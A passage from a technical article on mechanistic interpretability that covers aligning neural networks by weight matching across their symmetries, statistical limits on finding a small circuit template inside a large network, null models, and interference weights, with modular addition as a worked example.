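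Network A tests $x_2$ in its first layer and passes $x_1$ on for a later test. Network B does the reverse. There are four ways to order B's neurons. With two of them, averaging the weights of A and B cancels the first-layer weights, so the averaged network gives the same output for every input. With the other two, the averaged network only checks whether $x_1\le x_2$. All four averaged networks misclassify a quarter of the square.

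The example also shows that weight matching can fail to recognize neurons that compute exactly the same thing on the square. Counting biases, the ordering with the highest total score swaps the neurons in both layers, for a cosine similarity of 0.75. It pairs A's second-layer neuron for $x_1$ with B's neuron for $x_2$, and the other way round, so every neuron in that layer gets the wrong partner. If the second layer is paired correctly, the best similarity is only 0.375. The two first layers hold different quantities, so the second-layer neurons that read from them have different weights even when they compute the same thing.

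Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that barrier-free averaging is a property of the solutions training tends to find, not of the architecture. They add that the same trick could be embedded in larger networks, for example by letting some layers of a residual network pass their input on unchanged.

### The version for transformers

Reordering covers only a small part of a transformer's symmetries. Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to the rest, with a separate step for each kind of symmetry.

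For the residual stream they look for one rotation $R$ for the whole model. They collect the weights that touch the stream into one matrix per network and solve the Procrustes problem of rotating B's matrix onto A's, this time with weights in place of activations. Next they match the neurons of each MLP by linear assignment, after expressing both networks' weights in the same stream coordinates. For the attention heads they compare the QK and OV products, which do not depend on a head's internal coordinates. The cost of pairing head $i$ of A with head $j$ of B is

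$$C_{ij}=\big\lVert W_{QK}^{A,i}-R^{\top}W_{QK}^{B,j}R\big\rVert^2+\big\lVert W_{OV}^{A,i}-R^{\top}W_{OV}^{B,j}R\big\rVert^2 ,$$

and another assignment problem finds the pairing with the lowest total cost.

The steps depend on one another, because the rotation can only be fitted to rows that already correspond. In a language model, the embedding is a natural place to start, since its rows are already paired by token. When Theus and colleagues repeated the steps on vision transformers, the barrier between the networks kept falling for about five rounds. When they allowed the stream's coordinates only to be reordered, not rotated, repeating the steps brought no clear improvement.

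The recipe would need changes for current language models. With rotary embeddings, the cost should compare the products for each plane instead of $W_{QK}$ alone. In a SwiGLU layer, the score for two neurons has three parts, for the gate, up and down weights. The searcher should first fix the scale and sign of the up weights.

The most effective method in the paper is learned matching. It starts from the result of weight matching, mixes the two networks in proportions between 40:60 and 60:40, and adjusts the rotation and the pairings by gradient descent to lower the mixture's loss on training data. The table shows the loss barriers for vision transformers of width 256 and for two GPT-2-style language models of width 512, all with six layers:

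| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the rotation matters, since they differ only in which changes to the stream the method allows. For GPT-2, no method removes the barrier. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as usual, a barrier of 1.57 multiplies the perplexity by about 4.8, and one of 0.41 multiplies it by 1.5. The models are small, and the GPT-2 column comes from a single pair of models.

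Learned matching changed mainly the rotation and left the pairings of neurons and heads almost as weight matching had found them. This may mean that data adds little to the pairings, which would be encouraging for a search that uses only weights. It could also mean that learned matching is poor at changing the pairings it starts from. The method depends heavily on its starting point. It reached a zero barrier within two epochs when it started from weight matching, but a barrier remained after 15 epochs when it started from unaligned networks.

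Theus and colleagues also aligned a vision transformer of width 256 with one of width 512. The loss rose near the smaller network, but learned matching produced a path without a barrier by shifting the mixing proportions towards the larger one.

### What weight matching aligns

A natural explanation for these results is that matching brings two networks so close together that anything between them works too. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured the distances and found this explanation wrong. They used image classifiers and compared weight matching with a learned method that searches for the reordering with the lowest loss at the midpoint. Barriers can be negative here because the average sometimes beats both networks:

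| Network | Distance removed by weight matching | Barrier | Distance removed by learned matching | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.06 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.17 | 0% | 0.12 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.18 | 3% | −0.34 |
| MLP, MNIST | 20.3% | −0.03 | 9% | −0.04 |

The weights of independently trained networks are usually roughly perpendicular before matching. In that case, a 7% shorter distance corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, and a 20% shorter one to about 0.36. Ito and colleagues also estimated what the barrier would be if the networks were close enough for the loss to be nearly quadratic between them. For VGG11 the estimate was 2.96, but the measured barrier was 0.04.

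Their own explanation uses the singular value decomposition of each layer. Networks trained from different seeds have almost the same singular values, and reordering cannot change these anyway. What differs is the directions. Write $s_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ for the singular values and vectors of a layer in A, and $s'_j$, $u'_j$ and $v'_j$ for those in B after reordering. The dot product that weight matching maximises is then

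$$\sum_{i,j}s_i\,s'_j\,\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle\,\langle v_i,v'_j\rangle .$$

Two directions with singular values of 10 count 100 times as much in this sum as two directions with singular values of 1. Weight matching therefore aligns the leading directions first and does little to align the rest. The leading directions also affect the output most, because the inputs to a hidden layer lie mainly along them. Ito and colleagues scored the alignment on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The scores were near 0 before matching and rose after it, especially for the leading directions, but even those reached only about 0.2 in VGG11 and ResNet20.

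This account also fits the fact that stronger weight decay and higher learning rates make barriers easier to remove. Ito and colleagues found that both leave each layer with a smaller share of large singular values, so fewer directions need to line up.

### From merging to recognition

Recognizing a circuit requires pairing each template neuron with the host neuron that does the same job. A low barrier shows that the averaged network works, which is enough for merging, but it doesn't show that the pairing is correct. For example, suppose we average the network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with non-negative inputs, with a copy of itself whose two neurons are swapped. Every mixture still outputs $x_1+x_2$, so the barrier is exactly zero, even though each neuron for $x_1$ is paired with a neuron for $x_2$.

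In trained networks too, a reordering can make the average of two networks work without lining up their computations. The learned reorderings that Ito and colleagues examined had barriers about as low as those from weight matching, but the alignment of the leading directions was only 0.04 for VGG11 and 0.01 for ResNet20. A test with three networks, A, B and C, also suggests that the learned reorderings did not line up the computations. If neuron 5 of B and neuron 9 of C both do the job of neuron 2 of A, they should also match each other. After matching B and C separately to A, Ito and colleagues found that the barrier between B and C was smaller with weight matching than with the learned reorderings. A searcher can run this check whenever a third network is available.

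A high barrier also does not show that the pairing is wrong. Averaging networks changes the typical size of their activations, and a method called REPAIR restores the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activations. Crisostomi merged five VGG16 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and their average was 11% accurate, close to the 10% expected from guessing. REPAIR raised this to 62% with the same pairing of neurons. Measuring a barrier also requires running the network on data, so a barrier is behavioural evidence even when the alignment used only weights.

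The preference for leading directions is a more serious problem for a template search. A mechanism that matters on ordinary inputs probably contributes to the large singular values. A mechanism for one rare sequence of three tokens may consist of a few small weights that hardly affect the total score. Weight matching can then pair the rare mechanism's neurons with almost any others without noticeably worsening the overall alignment. It also gives every neuron a partner, including neurons that have no counterpart in the other network.

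The main alternative, activation matching, scores a pair of neurons by multiplying their activations on each example and summing the products. Each layer is then a separate assignment problem with an exact solution, so the method avoids both NP-hardness and dependence on random seeds. In image classifiers it gives much the same results as weight matching. Ainsworth and colleagues found similar barriers, though weight matching was orders of magnitude faster, and Ito and colleagues found that both methods align the same leading directions. Weight matching did better in transformers, but the comparison is uneven because the activation method used there can reorder the residual stream but not rotate it.

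When used to recognize a known circuit, weight matching and activation matching fail in different cases. In a ReLU network, a neuron that none of the examples activates scores zero with every partner, so activation matching pairs it arbitrarily, though its weights may still identify it. In the hand-built example with the square, weight matching pairs the second-layer neurons incorrectly, but activation matching could pair them correctly. A pairing on which both methods agree is therefore better evidence than a pairing from either alone, though the evidence is no longer purely structural.

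With more than two networks, the pairings can contradict one another. Crisostomi used the iterative method of Ainsworth and colleagues to map a network A to B, then to C and back to A. A's neurons ended up in a different arrangement, with a loss barrier between it and the original, so at least some of the pairings must have been wrong or arbitrary. Crisostomi's own method prevents such contradictions by matching every network to a shared ordering and optimising all layers together. In tests with five networks, it produced a more accurate averaged network than the earlier method, and the cosine similarity of the weights was about three times as high as before matching. However, because the method would give consistent pairings even to networks with nothing in common, consistency can no longer be used to test whether the pairings are right.

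Matching every network to one chosen reference is simpler. *DeepWeightFlow* does this to prepare 100 independently trained networks as examples for a model that generates new weights. The alignment helped when the networks were very large and made little difference at moderate size. Crisostomi found that the choice of reference matters. With five ResNet20 classifiers, the accuracy of the averaged network varied widely depending on which classifier was the reference, and fell as low as 65% for one of them. In a template search, the template is the obvious reference, but it may have only two neurons to match against the host's 512.

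## Finding a small template in a large network, and ruling out chance matches

Weight matching pairs every neuron of one network with a neuron of the other. A template of ten neurons can pair with only ten of the 2,048 neurons in a host layer, leaving the rest unmatched. This makes the search harder to set up and a good match easier to find by chance.

### Matching only part of a network

If the template and host use the same coordinates for their inputs and outputs, the searcher needs a partial assignment $\sigma$ that matches each of the $k$ template units to a different one of the host's $n$ units and maximizes the total score $\sum_i s(i,\sigma(i))$. This is still a linear assignment problem, but with a rectangular table of scores. For ten template neurons and 2,048 host neurons, the table has 20,480 entries, and standard methods find the best assignment exactly.

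Between two complete layers, the highest dot product and the smallest distance pick the same pairing. In a partial assignment they can disagree, because the total length of the matched weights depends on which host neurons the searcher selects. For example, a template neuron with weights $(1,1)$ has a dot product of 2 with an exact copy of itself and 10 with the unrelated neuron $(10,0)$. A search by dot product therefore favours neurons with large weights. The distances are 0 and 9.1, so a search by distance correctly picks the copy.

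The searcher must also decide whether the distance should include weights that are not in the template. In the earlier example, the host contained the XOR template, but one of its neurons also read a third input with a weight of 3. The searcher would reject the host if the distance included this weight and accept it otherwise. Finding circuits that share neurons with other mechanisms requires skipping such weights, but each skipped weight leaves one fewer chance to rule out an unrelated part of the host.

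The template's layers are unknown too. Any layer can pass information to any later one through the residual stream, so a two-layer template could occupy any of 496 pairs of layers in a 32-layer model. If each layer has 32 heads, a template with one head in each of its two layers has 507,904 possible positions.

A template unit may not correspond to a single host unit. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into sums of simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. They trained the pieces so that only a few would matter on any given input. Some of the pieces in the attention layers span several heads. A search that compares heads one by one would miss a template head that is spread across several host heads in this way.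 Allowing mixtures of heads gives the search far more candidates.

### The link to subgraph matching

When the template's units also connect to one another, the score for one pairing depends on the other pairings. Let $T_{ij}$ be the strength of the connection from template unit $i$ to template unit $j$, and let $H$ be the same table for the host. For units that communicate through a residual stream, the strength can be the dot product of one unit's writing direction and the other's reading direction. The task is then

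$$\min_{\sigma}\ \sum_{i\neq j}\big(T_{ij}-H_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}\big)^2 .$$

Looking for a known circuit in a network's weights amounts to finding a small graph inside a large one. Deciding whether a graph contains an exact copy of a smaller one is NP-complete, even if every connection is either present or absent. If the template's size is fixed, trying every placement takes time polynomial in the size of the network, but a ten-neuron template can be placed in a layer of 2,048 neurons in about $1.3\times10^{33}$ ways.

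Sussman, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Matched Filters for Noisy Induced Subgraph Detection*, study the case where the copy is imperfect. A method that rewards shared connections without penalising extra ones tends to place the template on any densely connected part of the host. This is the graph version of the drift towards large weights. Scoring absent connections as $-1$ instead of 0 corrects this, because an unexpected connection then counts against a placement.

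In one experiment, Sussman and colleagues hid a 40-node graph in a 500-node graph and searched for it by gradient steps from 200 random starting points. When no matching pairs of nodes were known in advance, the search matched very few nodes correctly, even when the copy was exact. With 15 known pairs and a correlation of 0.9 between template and copy, nearly every start recovered the whole matching. With seven known pairs, most starts failed, though the best of the 200 was often almost perfect. Templates that involve the vocabulary have such known pairs, since both models share their tokens.

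At high correlations, the correct matching also scored much better than all the others. A real search can check for the same gap. If the second-best match fits almost as well as the best, the best is only weak evidence that the template has been found. *Multiplex graph matching matched filters* (Pantazis, Sussman and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to networks with several kinds of connection. This suits transformers, because one head can feed another's queries, keys or values, and a chance match is less likely to fit all three.

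Very small templates are a problem however good the algorithm is. Take a random host graph of 2,048 nodes in which each possible connection exists with probability one half, and a template of ten nodes. The template specifies 45 connections, so a given placement fits exactly with probability $2^{-45}$. With $1.3\times10^{33}$ placements, we should expect about $4\times10^{19}$ exact fits by chance. In general, the template specifies $k(k-1)/2$ connections, and naming its nodes in the host takes about $k\log_2 n$ bits. Chance fits become rare only when

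$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}>k\log_2 n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k>2\log_2 n+1 .$$

For a host of 2,048 nodes, this means a template of more than 23 nodes. The 40-node template in a 500-node host was well above the limit of 19 for that host size. Real weights carry more information than whether a connection is present or absent, so a smaller template can be enough, but the same comparison determines how small it can be.

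### How much chance can achieve

The cosine between two random directions in 512 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$. If a template vector is compared with a single host vector chosen in advance, a cosine of 0.15 is therefore remarkable, because chance produces a value of at least 0.15 only about once in 3,000 tries.

A searcher who compares the template vector with all 2,048 neurons of a layer and reports the best cosine cannot. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a general bound for this situation. If $M$ scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and large deviations are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected maximum is at most $\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$ for some constant $C$. For normally distributed scores $C$ is $\sqrt2$, which gives

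$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2048}{512}}\approx0.17 .$$

This is slightly higher than the typical result, which is about 0.15. In a space of 64 dimensions, the width of many attention heads, it would be 0.41.

The table shows how the best match found by chance for a template vector in 512 dimensions improves as the searcher gains more choices. All the host's directions are random, so every match is due to chance.

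| What the searcher may choose | Typical best cosine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, give or take 0.04 |
| One of 2,048 directions | 0.15 |
| One of 2,048 directions, and its sign | 0.16 |
| One of 2,048 directions in any of 32 layers | 0.19 |
| A mixture of ten of the 2,048 directions | more than 0.4 |
| One rotation that aligns ten perpendicular template vectors with ten host directions | 0.998 on average |
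| A mixture of 512 independent directions | 1 |

Longer lists of candidates raise the best score only slowly, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Mixing host directions with freely chosen weights raises it far more. Ten directions chosen without reference to the template can be mixed to give a cosine of $\sqrt{10/512}\approx0.14$, and choosing the ten most useful ones roughly triples this. Any 512 independent directions span the whole space, so any template vector can be reproduced exactly by some mixture of them.

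The rotation's 0.998 follows from the solution to the Procrustes problem. When the template vectors are perpendicular and of unit length, the average cosine after the best rotation equals the average singular value of the matrix whose rows are the host directions. Random directions in 512 dimensions are so nearly perpendicular that all ten singular values are close to 1. The rotation therefore reaches 0.998 even without selecting the ten host directions.

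### What each symmetry leaves to compare

These results follow from counting how many numbers a symmetry leaves unchanged. Ten vectors in 512 dimensions have 5,120 coordinates, and if the coordinate system is fixed, all of them can be compared with the template. A rotation preserves only the vectors' inner products with one another and with themselves, because any two lists of vectors with the same inner products are related by a rotation or reflection. There are $k(k+1)/2$ of these inner products for $k$ vectors, or 55 for ten.

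| Freedom | Numbers that survive | For $k=10$, $d=512$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $kd$ | 5,120 |
| Scale of each vector | $k(d-1)$ | 5,110 |
| One rotation of the space | $k(k+1)/2$ | 55 |
| One rotation, and the scale of each vector | $k(k-1)/2$ | 45 |
| Any invertible map of the space | 0, if the vectors are independent | 0 |

The last row holds because, for any two sets of ten independent vectors, some invertible linear map turns one set into the other. So if an unrestricted linear map fitted between two networks carries the template's ten directions onto ten of the host's, that match is no evidence that the host contains the template.

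A rotation preserves the 45 pairwise cosines among ten directions, but these may be of little use in identifying a template. Suppose that the template consists of ten mutually perpendicular directions, and that the searcher accepts any ten host directions whose pairwise cosines all lie within 0.05 of zero. One random pair passes this test 74% of the time, and all 45 pairs pass about once in 700,000 tries. A layer of 2,048 random directions contains $3.5\times10^{26}$ sets of ten, so about $5\times10^{20}$ of them pass by chance.

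The useful evidence is overlaps that random directions would not have, especially overlaps between a direction that one unit writes along and a direction that another reads along. Any invertible change of basis, not only a rotation, preserves these write-read overlaps. If an invertible matrix changes every writing direction, its inverse must act on the reading side to preserve the function, and the two cancel in every overlap, as they do between the queries and keys of a head. The 100 overlaps between ten writers and ten readers are therefore preserved even when no overlaps among the writers are. Among all pairs of 2,048 random writers and 2,048 random readers in 512 dimensions, the largest overlap is typically a cosine of about 0.22. If a template requires an overlap of 0.8 between two particular units, random directions will almost never meet that requirement, but nearly every pair will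 meet a requirement that the two be unrelated.

A searcher can also fit the rotation to the embeddings instead of to the template, then apply it to the template without further adjustment. All 5,120 of the template's numbers are then available for the comparison. This works only to the extent that the embeddings determine the rotation in the directions the template uses.

### Charging a match for its free choices

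The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a way to keep such accounts. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures the quality of an explanation in bits:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

An explanation with many free parameters has a high first term, because those parameters could have taken many other values. The second term measures how unlikely the observed facts remain given the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of the two terms is lower.

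ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight binary inputs, which turns out to output TRUE on all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs one bit. Since an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, each output is then less surprising. Further patterns link the top and bottom halves of the circuit:

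| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates of the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With all the patterns, one half of the circuit is exactly the negation of the other, so their OR is always TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates is correct, but by itself it uses 15 bits and saves 15.08, so it is worthwhile only in combination with the last pattern.

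ARC applies this to a network's behaviour, but the same accounts work for a match between weights. The explanation is then the claim that certain host neurons are the template's neurons. Choosing ten ordered neurons from 2,048 costs

$$\log_2(2048\times2047\times\cdots\times2039)\approx110\text{ bits},$$

or 11 bits per neuron. A pair of layers in a 32-layer model costs another 9, and picking the template from a library of 100 costs 7. In return, the template makes the host's weights easier to predict. If the weights are roughly normal and a host neuron's $d$ weights have a correlation of $\rho$ with the template neuron's, knowing the template saves about

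$$\frac d2\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\ \text{bits}.$$

For ten neurons with 512 weights each, a correlation of 0.15 saves 84 bits, which is less than the 110 bits needed to specify the neurons. A correlation of 0.2 saves 151 bits, and one of 0.3 saves 348. The saving reaches 110 bits at $\rho\approx0.17$, the same value as the bound on the best chance cosine. Both calculations test whether a neuron resembles the template more than the best of 2,048 unrelated neurons would.

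Fitted rotations also add free parameters. A rotation that aligns ten vectors sets $5{,}120-55=5{,}065$ of their 5,120 numbers, so describing it takes about as many numbers as it explains, and an average cosine of 0.998 can be worthless. ARC compares its total to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical score that likewise penalizes a model for each free parameter.

This method's weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as surprising. The figures above assume that unrelated weights are independent and normally distributed. In trained networks, many neurons read from the same few directions, so an unrelated neuron can resemble the template far more closely than the formula predicts. Researchers can also fail to count some of their choices, such as the templates and scores they tried and abandoned.

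### When the true matching can be recovered

Statisticians have studied how similar two lists of vectors must be before anyone can tell which belong together. In the standard model, both lists contain $n$ random normal vectors in $d$ dimensions. Each vector in one list has a partner in the other, with a correlation of $\rho$ between their entries, and somebody has shuffled the second list. Jiao, Wu and Xu (2025), in *The broken sample problem revisited*, work out when one can detect that the lists are related at all, and compare this with earlier results on recovering the pairs. When $d$ is large compared with $\ln n$, the conditions are:

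| Goal | Condition | For $n=2048$, $d=512$ |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the lists are related | $\rho^2d$ much larger than 1 | $\rho$ well above 0.04 |
| Pair almost all vectors correctly | $\rho^2d>2\ln n$ | $\rho>0.17$ |
| Pair all vectors correctly | $\rho^2d>4\ln n$ | $\rho>0.24$ |

These are limits for very long lists, so they are only approximate for 2,048 neurons. The 0.17 recurs because a vector's true partner must have a higher cosine with it than any other candidate does. At a correlation of 0.1, about 24 of 2,048 unrelated neurons would have a higher cosine than the true partner typically has. Pairing every vector correctly is harder because it requires that none of the roughly two million possible swaps of two partners improves the score by chance.

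Wee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* that the middle threshold is all-or-nothing. Below it, no method can correctly pair any fixed positive fraction of the vectors as the lists grow. A searcher just below the threshold would still obtain a complete pairing with a respectable total score, but almost all of the pairs would be wrong.

Detection is easier because it does not require a pairing. The sum of a list of vectors is the same in any order, so a searcher can compare the sums of two lists without aligning them. If the lists are related, their sums have a correlation of $\rho$. At correlations between about 0.04 and 0.17, a searcher can therefore sometimes establish that two layers are related even though matching their neurons is impossible.

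That reassurance mostly disappears for small templates. Jiao and colleagues allow lists of different lengths, but they assume that the shorter one is a fixed fraction of the longer one. If only ten of 2,048 host neurons have partners in the template, the correlation between the sums falls to $\rho\sqrt{10/2048}\approx0.07\rho$. Even an exact copy would then score only about 1.6 standard deviations above chance in this test, so a searcher has to find the ten neurons to show that they exist.

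The task is easier when several networks contain the same circuit. Wee and colleagues show that with three noisy copies of a list instead of two, a fairly simple algorithm recovers nearly all the pairs once $\rho^2d$ exceeds $1.5\ln n$. In the example, this lowers the required correlation from 0.17 to 0.15. At that level, two of the copies alone would reveal nothing about the pairing. The third copy helps because a wrong match has to look right in three comparisons at once. *Shared information governs multi-view planted matching* (2026) gives a more general rule, that recovery becomes possible when a measure of the information the copies share exceeds $\ln n$, which is about the information needed to identify one vector's partner.

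All these theorems assume that the lists use the same coordinates, so they do not cover an unknown rotation of the residual stream, which would leave far fewer numbers to compare. They also assume that the vectors are spread evenly over all their dimensions. If a layer's incoming weights lay mainly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the second condition in the table would require a correlation of 0.55 within that subspace.

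### Null models

Because trained weights are not random normal numbers, a searcher also needs an empirical baseline. A null model describes weights without the circuit and shows how good a match chance alone would give. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, so some regions seemed to respond.

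*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying an interpretability method to randomised versions of a network as well as to the network itself. With $B$ such versions, each giving a best score $T_b$, the estimated probability of doing at least as well by chance is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With $B$ randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.01 for 100 versions. A searcher who tries 100 templates and wants an overall error rate of 5% needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less for each, and therefore at least 1,999 randomised versions.

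A result that clearly beats guessing can still fail against this baseline. The paper tested whether a simple classifier could read the sentiment of film reviews from the internal states of the language model BERT. The classifier did much better than guessing on every layer. But it did not do significantly better on any layer than on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights, although its advantage grew in later layers.

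For a template search, the choice of null model decides what the test can rule out:

- **Scrambled weights with the same spectrum.** The searcher decomposes each matrix as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, keeps the singular values and replaces the singular vectors with random ones. This preserves each matrix's size and effective rank. Shuffling the individual entries would usually spread the weights over more dimensions, making chance matches rarer than they should be. The searcher must also draw new vectors for each matrix separately, because applying one rotation to the whole residual stream changes nothing that an invariant can measure.
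- **Other heads in the same layer.** These keep everything that training does to a typical head, including its preference for certain directions. But a layer of GPT-2 small has only 12 heads, so a comparison with the other 11 cannot give a value below 0.083. Some of the others may also contain a version of the circuit.
- **Decoy templates.** Here the host stays as it is and the searcher changes the template, for example by connecting the same units in the wrong way. If decoys of the same size and strength match as well as the real template does, the match reflects general properties of the host. Published weight searches do not appear to use decoys.

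Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C2 — Structural Plausibility* requires claims about a circuit's weights to include at least a comparison with random heads from the same layer. Its examples are one direction with a cosine of 0.82 to a head's output weights in GPT-2 small and another with a cosine of 0.72. These values are too high for random directions to explain, but the guide doesn't report how many directions were searched or how the other heads in those layers scored, so the examples don't meet its own requirement.

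Whichever null model a searcher chooses, they need to rerun the whole search on every randomised host. Checking only the real host's winning position in the randomised hosts can make a chance match look significant. In a host of purely random directions, the best match has a cosine of about 0.15, and the same position in another random host would beat it only once in 3,000 tries. A full search, however, would find a direction that matches as well somewhere in about half of all random hosts.

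Earlier studies reported that larger neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. Many such studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best pair, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the correspondence between the inputs, took the maximum over all pairs of layers after each shuffle, and used these chance scores to adjust the observed ones. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall similarity disappeared, though networks still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows the same procedure and applies the same shuffle to all layers of a network, which preserves the relationships between them.

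*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applies the rule to single neurons. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one model, it finds the neuron with the most correlated activity in each of four other models trained from different seeds. It then repeats the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other models, and subtracts the correlation found this way as a baseline. Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3%, exceed the baseline by more than 0.5. The comparison uses activations, but a search through weights could subtract a baseline in the same way.

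### Connections that exist but do nothing useful

A match can pass all these tests and still be misleading, because some of a network's connections are by-products of limited space. A model with thousands of features and a residual stream a few hundred dimensions wide cannot give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, so unrelated features end up connected. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) defines interference weights as connections through the stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

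They trained a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of width 256 and 2.9 million parameters. They then multiplied out its matrices to get all the direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, about 331 million numbers in total. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Someone reading only the weights would have taken it for one of the clearest things the model had learned about "IN".

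To identify such weights, Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the model's output, which they call its effectiveness. For a sample of connections, they also measured whether removing the connection raises or lowers the loss. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, with no gap between them. But size is not always misleading, since a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these were very helpful.

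Another feature was active mainly on line breaks in computer code, although its largest positive incoming weights came from positions in the text and suggested that it tracked position. Position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant amount. The weight from the line-break token was small and hard to find among many others. A template that covers only one path into a unit can therefore match weights whose effect another path cancels.

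Null models help with only part of this problem. Scrambled weights also fit many directions into a small space, so they show how strong accidental connections usually are. In 256 dimensions, for example, the largest of 4,096 random overlaps is typically a cosine of about 0.22. But a null model does not show whether a particular connection above that level is useful. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is real, and a template containing it would match the host correctly.

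Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, while removing connections by size did much more damage, however many were removed. The remaining 30% still amount to about 100 million connections, far more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser description. Measuring effectiveness required running the model on about 537 million tokens, so the evidence separating useful connections from interference came from the model's behaviour rather than its structure.

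## When the same task is solved by weights that no symmetry relates

A host can solve the same task as the network that supplied a template and still contain no copy of the template. One possible reason is that the two networks differ by a parameter symmetry, which changes the weights without changing the function. They may also differ by a symmetry of the task, which relabels the inputs and outputs and turns one correct solution into another. Or they may differ in ways that no relabelling removes, because they use different algorithms, contain redundant or idle parts, or carry out the same step in different layers. Searching over parameter symmetries can undo only the first kind of difference.

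### Addition modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, a network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. For 50 and 70, for example, the answer is 7. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, describe the algorithm that earlier work had found in such networks. For a frequency $k$, write $\omega_k=2\pi k/113$. The embedding stores each number $a$ as $\cos(\omega_ka)$ and $\sin(\omega_ka)$, the hidden neurons turn these into the cosine and sine of $\omega_k(a+b)$, and the score for answer $c$ is a weighted sum of

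$$\cos\big(\omega_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

over the frequencies that the network uses. Every term is largest at the correct answer, so the frequencies reinforce one another there.

Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ have the same cosines and opposite sines, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies. One is enough to single out the right answer, but networks usually use several. A network that uses five can choose them in

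$$\binom{56}{5}=3{,}819{,}816$$

ways.

A task symmetry explains part of this freedom. Multiplying all numbers by a nonzero constant $u$ preserves addition, because $ua+ub=u(a+b)$. For example, doubling turns $50+70=7$ into $100+27=14$, which is also correct modulo 113. Since $\cos(\omega_k\,ua)=\cos(\omega_{uk}\,a)$, relabelling a network's numbers this way replaces each frequency $k$ by $uk$. The new network gives the same right answers, but its scores for the wrong answers change, so this is not a parameter symmetry. Because 113 is prime, any frequency can be turned into any other by a suitable choice of $u$. The random initial weights are drawn in the same way for every number, and a random choice of training examples favours no number on average, so a network is equally likely to learn each of the 56 frequencies.

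However, multiplication does not connect all the sets of five frequencies. The multipliers $u$ and $-u$ have the same effect on frequencies, so there are only 56 different rearrangements, and only the trivial one maps a set of five to itself. The 3,819,816 sets therefore fall into 68,211 classes of 56. Adding constants to the inputs does not connect these classes either, because it shifts the waves without changing their frequencies. If two networks use sets from different classes, no relabelling turns one network's solution into the other's, although most people would say that both run the same algorithm.

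Two random sets of five have no frequency in common 61% of the time. Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the embeddings of two such networks, with one row per number. Each column of $E_A$ is a mixture of waves at A's frequencies, and waves of different frequencies are perpendicular over the 113 numbers. Ignoring noise, $E_A^{\top}E_B=0$, and so

$$\langle E_A,\,E_BR\rangle=0\qquad\text{for every rotation }R.$$

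The cosine similarity of the two embeddings stays at zero under every rotation of the residual stream, so better optimisation would not find a rotation that aligns them.

### A template for the whole family

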